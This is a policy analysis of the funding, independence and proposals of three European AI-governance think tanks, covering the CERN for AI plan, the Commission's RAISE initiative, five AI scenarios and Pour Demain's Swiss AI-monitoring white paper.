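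Timing may account for some of the gap. When a donor pays in 2024 for work that continues into 2025, accountants often count only part of the payment as income for 2024, while a list of grants may show all of it. The gap may also exist because interface left some of the money out of the headline figures or accounted for it separately. Without Hewlett's core grant and everything listed under cybersecurity, the grants, donations and fees come to €1.816 million, only about €8,000 more than the stated total for those categories, though that could be a coincidence. But interface's stated income is also at least €450,000 below its spending, and it mentions no deficit, so the higher total may be closer to the money it had.

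There is a similar but smaller discrepancy in interface's total spending, which it gives once as €2.51 million and once as €2.31 million. The listed costs for staff, travel, infrastructure, services and other items add up to the lower figure.

interface has three rules on corporate money. It does not use such money for individual projects, it limits a company's donation to 5% of its total budget, and it "generally" accepts nothing from companies that its work directly affects. Siemens' €25,000 for core costs is far below the limit. But HiSolutions, a German cybersecurity consultancy, gave €10,000 that interface designates for its cybersecurity programme. That appears to conflict with the rule on projects, and perhaps with the one on affected companies.

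The 5% limit also doesn't cover some business links, because interface counts company-linked foundations as charities. The foundations connected to Bosch, Datev, Evonik and Zeiss gave a total of €217,000, almost exactly as much as Coefficient Giving. None of these companies develops leading general-purpose models, but some use AI in their products and have an interest in how the EU regulates it.

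Losing a large donor may be a more immediate risk to interface than pressure from one. The European AI & Society Fund's *Funding landscape review* (2023) warned that the organisations the fund supported relied heavily on Open Society, Bosch and Luminate, especially for core costs. A change of priorities at any of these donors could leave those organisations short of money. All three also fund interface, and together they gave it €589,000 in 2024, about 22% of its listed funding.

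### Pour Demain

Pour Demain's donors are unconfirmed, as is its budget for any year. The donors could be Swiss foundations, international AI safety funders, private individuals or a mixture of these. This doesn't mean that the group hides its finances, because they may appear on its website, in the EU's lobbying register or in its donors' grant lists.

An entry for Pour Demain in the EU register would show its total annual budget, but not how much it spent on the AI Act or the code of practice. According to LobbyFacts, a website that tracks lobbying in Brussels, non-commercial organisations have had to give their total annual budget since September 2021, while companies give their yearly spending on lobbying. To show that spending, Pour Demain's accounts would have to separate its Swiss work from its EU work, and AI from its other subjects.

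### Do donors linked to effective altruism steer them?

Think tanks don't charge officials for advice, so someone else has to pay for it. HCSP (2026), a study of Brussels think tanks by the French government's planning commission, calls them a valuable resource for decision-makers but also "vehicles of influence".

Much of the recent criticism concerns American money. Follow the Money's investigation *The hidden U.S. influence on Europe’s policymaking* found that the most influential think tanks in Brussels get a third of their funding from US sources. The Good Lobby's *What if US interest drives Brussels most influential think tanks* puts the amount at at least €115 million of about €350 million. It also reports that Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than €7 million on leading Brussels think tanks in 2023, and argues that relying on such donors can undermine independence.

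interface's accounts resemble this pattern in one respect. Hewlett, Coefficient Giving and Open Society are all based in the United States, and they gave about 35% of the money it listed for 2024. But none of that came from a technology company, and the three foundations have different interests. A donor's nationality reveals little about what it wants from a think tank.

The more specific argument concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. Many of its supporters consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious threats. According to the argument, donors with this view pay for several apparently separate think tanks, which press officials to concentrate on extreme risks from the most capable models. Officials may believe they are hearing from several independent experts when a few donors fund them all.

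The argument combines claims about shared funding, shared views and control, and each needs its own evidence.

#### Shared funding

Showing that two groups depend on the same donors would require donor lists from both, preferably with amounts for the same year. The published lists of the Centre for Future Generations and interface have no donor in common. Interface's list includes Coefficient Giving, and the centre's includes Giving What We Can USA, ACX Grants and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

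The funder lists are fairly good evidence that no single funder is behind both interface and the Centre for Future Generations, though the lists have gaps. The one from interface covers 2024, while the centre's is more recent, and a common funder could be giving through an intermediary. The same comparison isn't possible for Pour Demain.

Both groups receive some money linked to effective altruism. Giving What We Can is part of the movement, Coefficient Giving has long been close to it, and ACX Grants draws on many of the same people. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's support for AI safety does not by itself show a link to the movement. It is unknown how much of the centre's income these donors provide, apart from the small ACX grant. Coefficient Giving provided about 8% of interface's listed funding, too little to make it the dominant donor.

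#### Shared views

Donors usually fund groups they already agree with, so shared opinions do not show that the money changed a group's views. To show that, a critic would have to compare what the group wrote before and after a grant.

The Centre for Future Generations published its five AI scenarios in June 2025. Its ACX grant paid for salaries from January 2026, so the grant can't be why the centre wrote the scenarios. The grant did pay for later work, including updates to the scenarios and a study that tested policy options against them.

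Some of the agreement came from personal contacts and expertise rather than grants. In its application, the centre said that experts from Open Philanthropy, RAND and several AI research groups had given input on the scenarios. David Janků, a former researcher at the centre, founded Effective Thesis, a nonprofit whose aim is close to effective altruist thinking. People with this background might well write about catastrophic AI risk regardless of who paid them.

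In its application, the centre also openly stated a political aim, to "build awareness and urgency" among European policymakers. It chose those words for a donor likely to welcome them. The centre's scenarios ranged from slower progress to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, so it had not committed to a single forecast. Still, work funded on those terms is best read as advocacy as well as analysis.

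Donors can shape policy debate without asking for any change to a report, because they decide which researchers can work full-time. For example, the Astralis Foundation's call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make advanced AI safer. It describes the projects the funders want and those they won't fund. Neither Astralis nor its partner, Macroscopic Ventures, is on the donor lists of the centre or interface. But such a call can lead a small group that needs money to work on that subject instead of, say, AI in hiring.

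#### Control

Showing that a donor controls a group requires evidence that the donor could make it write, change or withdraw something. This might be a grant agreement that lets the donor approve texts, a message asking for a different conclusion, or a finding that the group dropped after the donor complained. A donor's seat on the board would also count, although it would show only that the donor could influence the work, not that it had.

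Nothing like this is on record for the donors linked to effective altruism. The clearest overlap between funding and authority is at the Centre for Future Generations, where Schuurman chairs the foundation's board and provided seed funding through Dreamery. The other board members can outvote him, however, and it is common and legal for a co-founder to fund his own organisation. The centre describes Dreamery as a supporter of climate and pro-European causes, not of effective altruism.

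interface has the more explicit rule against control. It states that funders have no influence over its topics, methods, proposals or public positions. The part about topics is hard to accept in full. When a donor restricts a grant to semiconductors, interface may still reach its own conclusions, but it can't use the money to hire someone for AI governance. The rule is more believable for what its researchers write once they have a subject.

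The centre's published principles mostly limit who may give it money. They commit the centre to independence and to being "cause-neutral and solution agnostic", but do not separately ban donors from influencing its findings. Negele and colleagues state that the centre and RAND started the research for their joint report on AGI independently, with money from operations and philanthropic donors. They add that RAND's donors have no influence over its findings.

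Critics can hold the groups to such statements. But these are the groups' own accounts, and an outsider would need the grant agreements, or former staff willing to talk, to check whether practice matches the rules.

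## What has the Centre for Future Generations proposed on advanced AI?

The Centre for Future Generations has written mostly about what European governments should build, fund and prepare for, and less about the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. Its best-known proposal is a CERN for AI, a large public laboratory named after the physics laboratory near Geneva. The centre set out the idea in two long reports published in September 2024 and January 2025.

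### What problem would a CERN for AI solve?

In the 2024 report *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues wrote that Europe regulates AI but builds little of it. The best European general-purpose model then ranked 11th on a leaderboard where users compare chatbots. The EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 specialised AI chips between them, most from an older generation, while Microsoft reportedly aimed to have 1.8 million by the end of 2024. Of the researchers who went to graduate school in Europe, only 71% stayed to work there, and more than 13% left for the United States.

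Juijn and colleagues attribute this to a lack of scale. European investors take fewer risks, companies face many national markets, and governments spread public money over too many projects. In one such project, 16 member states shared less than €100 million to train models in their own languages.

They also argued for a public laboratory on safety grounds. Nobody yet knew how to make the most capable AI reliably trustworthy, and they thought companies copied one another's methods and so were unlikely to find out. A public laboratory could run three to ten research programmes at once and choose approaches that companies neglect. These include interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, and designing systems with mathematically proven limits on what they can do.

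### What would it cost?

Juijn and colleagues estimated that the laboratory would cost €31.5 billion over three years. This would buy 200,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, which they thought would make the laboratory competitive with the leading companies by 2026.

| Item | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | Adds 28% to the chip price within racks and 15% between them |
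| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, with the equipment 80% in use |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Lump sum |

Two of these items don't follow from the assumptions. Energy should come to about €0.9 billion and the connections to about €5.6 billion. The differences almost cancel out, so the total is still about right.

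The estimate is narrower in scope. The centre puts the average life of an AI chip at four years, so the laboratory would soon have to replace its most expensive equipment. The estimate was also for the cost of catching up by 2026, and a laboratory approved now would need newer chips, probably many more of them.

The plan would cost about €10.5 billion a year, roughly three-quarters of what the EU spends on its main research programme, Horizon Europe. Juijn and colleagues considered it unrealistic to move that much from the existing EU budget. They suggested borrowing jointly, as the EU did during the pandemic, or combining money from the Commission, member states and companies. Borrowed money has to be repaid, so they wanted the laboratory to earn enough to pay for itself.

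### Who would run it?

*Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' 2025 blueprint, addresses questions that the first report left open and recommends a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that the EU can set up for research under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The centre had asked the nonprofit The Good Lobby to compare six existing institutions, including CERN. A Joint Undertaking came out best because it can take public and private money, set its own pay and admit countries outside the EU. It is also quicker to create than a new treaty organisation like CERN, which would take years. One such body, EuroHPC, which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it.

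The founding members would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote, pay more than partial members and have access to the most sensitive research. Partial members would take part only in less sensitive work. Members could suspend a country's voting rights, or expel it for a serious breach such as passing on protected technology.

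Research would follow two tracks. Some programmes would copy ARPA, the American defence research agency that created a forerunner of the internet. A programme director would have five to seven years and a lot of freedom to pursue one ambitious goal with universities and companies across Europe. Sensitive projects and those that train very large models would have permanent teams at a central site. At least 25% of computing and staff spending would go to basic research on making AI reliable and understandable, because the centre feared that the pursuit of quick commercial results would crowd it out.

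In *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations proposed a governance plan that would give politicians the final say. Each member country would nominate one person to a Member Representative Board, and the other countries would have to approve the choice by a supermajority. The Commission might also have a seat, to break ties. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested. The board would appoint and could replace the executive director, decide on new members and approve major decisions about expanding programmes or releasing models. It would stay out of daily management, because the centre worried that governments would otherwise steer money to their own industries.

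Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the laboratory was still pursuing its original purpose, and would publish part of its audits. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on when to expand a programme or release a model.

### How would it keep its models safe?

The security plan uses a RAND scale that runs from level 1 (protection against amateurs) to level 5 (protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable state hackers). Most research would be open and need only level 1 or 2. Models above a risk threshold and sensitive work on cyber defence would need level 3 or 4. Level 5 would come later, if at all. But a laboratory that could compete with OpenAI or Google would attract the most capable attackers from the start. Juijn and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for being unable to keep state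 hackers out, and their own plan would at first have a similar weakness.

The laboratory would also have a unit to collect reports of AI incidents and dangerous capabilities, assess them and warn the right authorities. It would be independent of regulators, so that companies could report a problem without handing evidence to the body that might fine them.

The laboratory would release its models under tighter rules as they became more capable. It would publish early models for anyone to use and give copies of models too risky to publish only to approved companies. The most dangerous models would stay on the laboratory's servers, and customers would pay to use them remotely.

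A Safety and Security Framework, like those the AI Act's code of practice requires of companies, would set the thresholds for these changes. A separate plan would specify in advance when the laboratory needs stricter internal controls, so its managers wouldn't have to design them during a crisis.

The proposal is weakest on the independence of the people who would apply these rules. The Scaling and Deployment Board would help write the safety framework and then audit the laboratory's compliance with it. Final approval would rest with representatives of governments that had invested billions and could earn money from a release. No outside body would formally oversee them. The centre wants democratic control, but elected governments can also want to release a product too soon.

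### Does the argument hold up?

The case for the laboratory depends on five claims:

1. Advanced AI will matter so much that Europe can't afford to lose access to it.
2. Europe can't rely on foreign companies to supply it on acceptable terms.
3. Regulation alone won't make their models trustworthy.
4. Only a large, concentrated European project could compete.
5. A public laboratory could make AI more trustworthy than private companies do.

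Juijn and colleagues compared losing access to advanced AI with losing electricity in the 20th century. The comparison was bold in 2024, but two more years of rapid progress have made it more convincing. Their evidence that foreign companies might cut off Europe's access was weaker. Apple and Meta had held back some AI products from the EU, but European businesses could still buy the leading models.

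The argument about regulation is strong because someone can use a model that was never sold in the EU to attack European computers. Juijn and colleagues also pointed out that work on the AI Act began in 2020 and that some of its duties would apply only in 2027. The EU has since postponed some of them again.

Concentrating the computing power makes technical sense because chips that train a model together must exchange data very quickly, so Juijn and colleagues wanted at most five sites. They also argued that a small investment would earn almost nothing, since a few companies take most of the market. Their graph of this uses invented numbers, as its caption acknowledges, so it illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it.

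The last claim is the hardest to support. A public laboratory could afford to try methods that might never make money, but Juijn and colleagues accept that any of them might fail. In a later consultation response, the centre cited its own earlier report that other industries spend 50% to 90% of their research budgets on safety, compared with about 2% in AI. If these figures are right, companies are neglecting the problem, but it doesn't follow that a new laboratory would solve it.

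#### Cost

The centre responds to critics of the price that a cheaper laboratory would be a riskier investment, because it would produce models that nobody wanted. If the project failed, the owners could recover some of the money by renting out the chips, but less each year as the chips aged.

In January 2025, a week before the blueprint came out, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $100 billion in American data centres. The centre responded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently done well with far fewer resources. A few months later it made nearly the opposite point, that even an efficient newcomer like DeepSeek had needed billions of dollars of equipment. Both statements can be true, but together they suggest that Europe could do useful research for much less than €31.5 billion and might still not catch up if it spent the full amount.

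#### Talent

The plan needs 3,000 staff in a field where companies offer the best researchers millions in shares. The centre proposes to attract them with high pay, plenty of computing power, well-known scientific leaders and a single attractive location. The UK's AI Security Institute has hired respected researchers in this way.

EuroHPC is a less encouraging example. It has the legal form the centre recommends, yet it missed its hiring target in 2023 and ended up with 36 staff. The centre blames unclear responsibilities and restrictions that EuroHPC imposed on itself. A new Joint Undertaking could avoid these problems, but only if member states accepted salaries far above those of their own officials.

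#### Speeding up a race

Juijn and colleagues blame competition between AI companies for careless releases, but the laboratory they propose would be another competitor. They respond that it would explore different methods instead of trying to beat American companies with theirs, and that it would set a standard that pushes others to be more careful.

This is only a partial answer. According to the blueprint, the laboratory should be able to "one day responsibly push the envelope of AI capabilities". The blueprint reserves a quarter of spending for basic research, so up to three-quarters could go to larger models, applications and hardware. Discoveries about reliability can also make AI more capable, and rivals could copy whatever the laboratory published. The effect on the race would depend on what the laboratory chose to build and release, and a government that feared falling behind would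 press it to move faster.

#### A mission that is too broad

The laboratory would study the basic science of AI, train large models, design hardware and develop applications for medicine, electricity grids and cybersecurity. The centre also expects it to strengthen Europe's economy and security from its first day. Separate research tracks and the Mission Alignment Board would help to organise this work, but they wouldn't determine which goal takes priority when money is short.

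The comparison with CERN makes the mission look simpler than it is. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, CERN's main job has been to provide extremely expensive equipment for particle physics, and it has concentrated on fundamental science. It has no commercial rivals. The AI laboratory would also have expensive equipment, but it would keep secrets, sell licences and compete with some of the world's richest companies.

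### What did the Commission do with the idea?

In July 2024, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Juijn and colleagues quoted this promise in their report two months later, so the report can't have prompted it. Others had also suggested a CERN for AI by then. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki acknowledged the earlier proposals but thought they focused too narrowly on the use of AI in science and universities.

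The Commission responded in April 2025 by announcing RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. During the consultation that followed, the Centre for Future Generations used its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* to ask for an institution independent of the Commission, with its own researchers at a central site and further programmes around Europe. EMBL, a molecular biology laboratory funded jointly by several countries, proposed a different model in *A European strategy for AI in science* (2025). It wanted organisations like itself to coordinate the many existing AI projects.

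RAISE turned out to be much closer to EMBL's model. The European Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025) describes it as a "virtual institute". It would connect existing scientists rather than create a new physical institute, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. The pilot was worth €107 million, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 107m resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025). That is about 0.3% of the cost of the centre's laboratory, although the Commission also planned to move €600 million of research money into large computing centres.

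The centre responded the day after the Commission published its strategy, in October 2025. The Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* argues that the Commission had to choose between three designs:

- **Support for universities.** RAISE could give academics money and computing power. The centre thought this useful but doubted that it would make Europe more independent, because foreign companies might be the ones to profit from the research.
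- **An innovation agency.** RAISE could pursue practical breakthroughs in the way ARPA does. It would then need managers who can take risks and act quickly, and the centre considered a network run by consensus too slow for that.
- **A laboratory for advanced AI.** RAISE could train leading models itself. It would then need its own staff and far more money, sooner than the next long-term EU budget could provide it.

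The centre complained that RAISE attempted parts of all three but had the structure and funding for, at most, the first. This was a fair criticism of a small network with large aims. It also applies to the centre's own plan, which combines an innovation agency with an advanced laboratory, though that plan has a budget and structure meant for both.

Irgens and Hoos, who help to lead Cairne, a European association of AI researchers, were harsher. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, they accused the Commission of borrowing the CERN label for something much smaller. They wanted a group of willing countries to build a real CERN for AI.

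RAISE has since grown as a network. In October 2026 it opened an online hub where researchers can find data, computing power and expertise, as EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) announced. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and others had made the first pledges under a scheme to give scientists models, computing power or other help. This may be valuable to researchers, but RAISE still lacks the central laboratory that the centre wanted, and is close to the science-focused idea that Reddel and Pataki had called too narrow.

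#### What the centre can take credit for

In its annual report for 2025, the Centre for Future Generations says that its blueprint "helped move the idea to the top of the EU agenda". According to a caption on the same page, it wrote both reports after von der Leyen had mentioned the idea. The centre therefore cannot have been the source of her promise, but its reports may have kept officials interested and given them details to discuss while the Commission was planning RAISE.

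The centre had access to people who took part in that discussion. Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, commented on a draft of the blueprint, and Pataki had worked for her as a parliamentary assistant. But her comments don't show that the proposal changed the Commission's plans, and the design of RAISE suggests that the centre lost the main argument.

### Five ways AI could develop

In June 2025 the centre published *Advanced AI: possible futures*, a set of five scenarios for the next decade of general-purpose AI. Its staff developed the scenarios through their own research and workshops with outside experts. They later began to link the scenarios to measurable indicators, such as world economic output and unemployment, so that readers could see which scenario the world was starting to resemble.

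| Scenario | What happens | Europe's main task |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows as data runs short and AI agents remain unreliable | Use widely available models well and limit their misuse |
| Big AI | Progress continues, and a few companies control it | Keep alternatives to suppliers that could dictate terms |
| Arms Race | The US and China compete, and safety comes second | Avoid having to depend on either side |
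| Diplomacy | A serious incident, or strong evidence of catastrophic risk, brings governments together | Help to design an agreement and check that others keep it |
| Takeoff | AI automates its own research and improves ever faster | Keep control of systems that people no longer fully understand |

The Centre for Future Generations' *'Business-as-Usual' AI future is Impossible, Warns New Scenario Analysis* (2025) concludes that society will change a great deal in all five of its scenarios. This partly reflects which futures the centre chose to include. Still, the warning against assuming that little will change has held up, because Plateau looks the least likely of the five after the progress of the past two years.

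The scenarios can also overlap. For example, competition between the US and China could lead directly to a takeoff, and a frightening takeoff could bring both countries to negotiate. Someone who considers each separately could miss the problems that arise when two happen together.

According to the centre's annual report, the Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report referred to some of the centre's thinking about how AI could affect work. The exact passage is unconfirmed, as is whether the Commission used the centre's work for more than background. In its funding application on Manifund, the centre said the scenarios had "already influenced thinking" among officials at the OECD, the Commission and national governments, but it named no decision that had changed as a result.

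### Which policies would help in every scenario?

A government that plans for only one future may be poorly prepared for a different one. In *AI Preparedness*, published in April 2026, the Centre for Future Generations looks for policies that would be useful in all five scenarios.

The staff began with more than 40 options, some of them from the centre's December 2025 report with RAND on AGI. Evaluators judged how urgent each option was, how likely politicians were to accept it, how hard it would be to carry out and how well it would work in each scenario. They also stated how confident they were in recommending each option and picked their ten favourites. The centre kept 20 options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many votes. It marked an option as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw a serious danger in some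 scenario.

This is a sensible way to organise expert opinion, but the results are still opinions, and different evaluators might have chosen other policies. The method can also test a policy only against futures the centre had already imagined.

The 20 policies fall under three headings. Six would "build" Europe's economic capacity, for example by making it easier to construct data centres. Seven would "defend" Europe against cyberattacks and dependence on foreign suppliers. The other seven would help it "lead" international AI policy, partly through safety research.

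The centre considers a single European capital market one of its most urgent proposals. Countries would align their rules on insolvency and financial supervision to make it easier to invest in AI companies anywhere in the EU. In 2023, European companies received only 6% of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups. European pension funds put 0.018% of their assets into venture capital, compared with 1.9% in the US. The centre expects the reform to matter most in the Big AI and Arms Race scenarios, where the ability to raise money decides who can compete. In Takeoff it would help Europe act quickly, and in Plateau it would fund the use of existing AI. But the centre also rates the reform as very difficult and politically unlikely.

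Another policy would prepare Europe to check whether countries comply with an international agreement on AI. If the US and China agreed to limit the training of new models, each would want proof that the other was complying. Europe could offer ways to track AI chips and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. This would be most useful in the Diplomacy scenario. The policy would need the cooperation of chipmakers, most of which are outside Europe, and of the US and Chinese governments, which might not accept Europe as neutral.

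The centre warns governments not to pick only the policies they like, because many depend on one another. A CERN for AI, for instance, would need new data centres. The warning is reasonable, but it weakens the centre's scoring of individual policies. No government is likely to adopt all 20, and if a policy works only as part of a package, its score is a poor guide to what would happen if a government adopted it alone.

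A CERN for AI is still on the list, but as a long-term goal rather than one of the six most urgent policies. In 2024 the centre warned that the next few months could "make or break" the project and that this might be Europe's last chance to catch up. The centre has not explained the change, but the Commission's choice of the much smaller RAISE may have made a quick start look unrealistic.

Only a few of the 20 policies directly concern the rules for companies that provide general-purpose models. One would promote the EU's code of practice as a minimum standard for the rest of the world, and another would simplify EU digital law while keeping its protections. Nine policies involve funding or investment, seven involve legislation and four involve both. Much of the legislation covers areas such as finance and company law.

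### Later work and Arq

The centre's Enforcement Tracker deals more directly with companies' duties. Besides the AI Act, it covers EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. It could have had little to record on general-purpose models before the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. It should become more useful as the Office moves from asking questions to making decisions.

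The Centre for Future Generations has changed the focus of its AI programme since the AI team moved to Arq. It now says the aim is to help policymakers decide how much autonomy AI systems should have. Examples in its annual report range from decisions about welfare payments to the choice of military targets. Its list of flagship publications includes the five scenarios but neither of the reports on a CERN for AI.

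It is unconfirmed whether Arq still campaigns for the laboratory or has published any research under its own name. The best-known work by its staff since the move is *Europe 2031*.

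## What has Pour Demain argued in Switzerland and Brussels?

In its earliest known proposal, from 2022, Pour Demain asked the Swiss government to find out where organisations were using AI and what effects it had, a far more modest request than a European laboratory. Its later work in Brussels concerns the companies that build general-purpose models, but its most substantial public text on them explains the rules and contains few demands.

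Switzerland is outside the EU, so the AI Act is not Swiss law. But Swiss companies that operate in the EU market have to comply with it, as Gabriel Meier of the law firm MLL Legal told SWI swissinfo.ch, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service. A Swiss hospital or electricity company that serves only local customers is subject mainly to Swiss rules, and Pour Demain studied such organisations first.

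### A proposal to monitor AI

During the Swiss parliament's 2022 summer session, Pour Demain held a workshop with the Franxini Project, an initiative of the science think tank Reatch. Members of the National Council, parliament's larger chamber, met civil servants, researchers and business representatives. Reatch and Pour Demain turned the discussion into a white paper, *Monitoring artificial intelligence*, which recommends that the federal government regularly collect evidence on what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

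Most of the government's AI work at the time covered only its own use of the technology, although most Swiss AI was outside the administration. Nobody knew, for example, how often AI systems made mistakes in the power supply or in sorting job applications. Members of the National Council had already submitted motions calling for monitoring in the first half of the year, before the white paper called for it. It is unconfirmed whether Pour Demain was involved in those motions.

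Reatch and Pour Demain proposed starting with two pilot projects. The first would look at one AI application in one part of the country's critical infrastructure, such as image recognition in hospitals. A federal or cantonal health authority would commission the study, and its own staff or a university would carry it out. The researchers would begin with existing sources, including patents, scientific publications and hospitals' public statements, and could then survey the hospitals. The study would show how common the systems were, and the authority could then decide whether to investigate further.

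The second pilot would work out what else to monitor. Researchers would draw up criteria and use them to choose among subjects such as self-driving cars, surveillance, social media and weapons. They would also compare ways of gathering data, from surveys of IT managers to automated web searches. The organisers wanted to give special attention to neglected subjects, such as energy companies' use of AI.

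The plan was easy for politicians to support because it put no new duties on companies, and the organisers thought the authorities' existing legal powers were enough for the pilots. The organisers also told businesses that monitoring would reveal new markets for AI. The results were meant to provide a basis for safety tests and quality labels, so stricter measures could follow.

One objection was that the government should not single out one technology, because it might miss important developments in others. The organisers acknowledged this risk but answered that specialists would produce better results on AI than a general technology survey, and that the government could still watch other technologies separately.

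A more serious weakness is that the first pilot would count the hospitals that use image recognition without measuring how often it misses a tumour, the kind of failure that made monitoring seem urgent. Researchers would need test results or patient records to measure that, but the organisers promised companies that they would not seek more information than an ordinary customer could expect. That promise probably made the plan more acceptable to business, but it would have made the most dangerous faults harder to find.

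The plan also treated AI as separate tools, each with its own sector. Pour Demain's newspaper article calling for a clearer view of AI in Switzerland appeared about two weeks before ChatGPT came out. Hospitals, banks and schools can all use a model of that kind at the same time, so a fault in it can affect all of them, and checking one sector at a time is a slow way to find it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models address this by putting duties on the company that makes the model.

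### The study of energy and health

In 2023 Pour Demain published its own study of critical infrastructure. It interviewed experts from 38 Swiss organisations in energy and healthcare, the two sectors the white paper had used as its main examples. The study therefore looks like a small private version of the first pilot, though Pour Demain may not have planned it that way.

The experts expected both sectors to adopt AI quickly. According to the summary of Pour Demain's *Navigating the AI Landscape in Switzerland*, the hoped-for benefits included more personalised treatment, less work for medical staff and a more resilient power grid. The interviews also brought up three problems:

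- **Liability.** The experts were unsure who would be responsible when an automated decision caused harm. If a hospital follows a program's wrong advice, for instance, the blame could fall on the doctor, the hospital or the software company.
- **Security and control.** They worried about whether they could use AI systems fairly and securely and keep them under control.
- **Certification.** They lacked the evaluation schemes and certificates that are common for other technologies in their industries. Without these, a buyer has to judge a product's safety alone or trust the seller.

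A recognised certificate could help a hospital show, in a liability dispute, that it had chosen its software carefully. Without a certificate or clear liability rules, an organisation may put off using a helpful system or unknowingly use a bad one.

Interviews with 38 organisations are a reasonable way to identify such concerns, but not to estimate how common they are in Swiss energy and healthcare. How Pour Demain chose the organisations is unconfirmed. If it approached those already interested in AI, or if those most willing to talk took part, the study would be weak evidence about the rest. The summary describes what experts feared and includes no count of accidents or errors. The study's policy recommendations are also unconfirmed, so it isn't clear whether Pour Demain wanted new laws, voluntary certificates or more of the monitoring it had proposed a year earlier.

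The Swiss Federal Office of Energy later commissioned the consultancy Eraneos to study how AI affects the security of the energy supply. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Energieversorgung* (Holles and Fulterer-Burkart, 2025) presents the results. The study is close to what the white paper had asked for, since a federal office paid outside experts to examine AI in critical infrastructure. But it has no known link to Pour Demain's work, and the office had good reasons of its own to look into the subject by 2025.

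### Swiss law and the Council of Europe convention

In November 2023, the Swiss government ordered a review of ways to regulate AI that would take account of the AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Federal Office of Justice concluded that existing Swiss law fully applies to AI, but that Switzerland would have to change some of it to ratify the convention. The main report to the government, the Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (February 2025), listed the transparency of AI-based decisions among the new legal challenges. Pour Demain had raised the same concern in 2022.

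After the review, Switzerland could either adapt its existing laws or pass a general AI law like the EU's. Meier recommended a general framework close to the AI Act. Pour Demain's position is unconfirmed. Its best-documented contribution is David Marti's article on the convention, which appeared during the review. Weblaw gives the subtitle as "origin, content, outlook", which suggests that Marti was explaining the convention to lawyers more than campaigning for ratification, although he may have argued for a particular course in the outlook section.

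### A guide to the EU code

According to the OECD, Jimmy Farrell has worked in Brussels on recommendations to the EU for the responsible development and use of general-purpose AI. He also has an author page at Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy. The titles and contents of Pour Demain's policy papers on general-purpose AI are unconfirmed, as are the subjects of Farrell's articles, so it is unclear what Pour Demain has asked of model providers and the AI Office in these texts.

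The guide to the code of practice that Farrell wrote with Tekla Emborg covers the code's purpose and contents, which companies it affects, who signed it, how the Commission will enforce it and how the experts drafted it. A provider could use it to work out whether the code applies to its model and what signing would involve. The guide is free to read on the Future of Life Institute's website about the AI Act. The institute, which employs Emborg, says the site's newsletter has more than 50,000 subscribers.

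The guide lists Farrell at Pour Demain as the email contact for further questions. Answering them is a practical way for a small group to gain standing, since it takes one knowledgeable person and almost no money. A company lawyer, journalist or parliamentary assistant who gets a useful answer may come back to Farrell later, perhaps to ask what he thinks of the rules. He can also learn from their questions which duties companies find unclear, and pass that on to the AI Office.

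It is unknown how much Pour Demain has gained in this way. The subscriber figure measures the newsletter's reach, not how many people read the guide or wrote to Farrell. The site belongs to the Future of Life Institute, a much larger and better-known organisation, so many readers probably associate the guide with the institute. Readers may also value a clear explanation of the rules without adopting the writer's opinion of them.

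The guide is mostly descriptive, but Farrell and Emborg's wording sometimes shows their own view. They wrote that those calling for more staff at the AI Office had "pointed out" the need, which treats the need as a fact. This is the closest they come in the guide to making a demand of the AI Office, and the demand is reasonable given how few people the office had. But their organisations wanted strong enforcement, and many readers would take the guide for neutral reference material.

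The version of 14 August 2025 also has some flaws. Its list of 25 signatories omits Google, probably by mistake, since Farrell and Emborg named only Meta and the Chinese developers as notable absentees. The guide puts the number of companies with models above the systemic-risk threshold at 11 in one place and at 5 to 15 in another. It is also dated, since it still discusses the Commission's former power to give the code general validity. None of this is serious, but a group that builds its reputation on explaining the rules has to keep its explanations up to date, which is a burden for a small staff.

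### Help for other experts

Pour Demain has also assisted researchers at other organisations. Torchio and Goodger (2025) wrote *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a policy brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, about two months after the final code appeared. The brief thanks experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for "valuable contributions" but doesn't name them or describe what they contributed.

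Torchio and Goodger called the code an acceptable compromise and asked for changes when the Commission next revises it. They said providers should send the AI Office interim reports before releasing a model, because regulators might otherwise learn of a dangerous capability too late. They also wanted the code to cover more risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and ways of collecting copyrighted material other than web crawling. They argued that the AI Office should hire more technical experts and that the Commission should set rules for how it drafts such codes in future.

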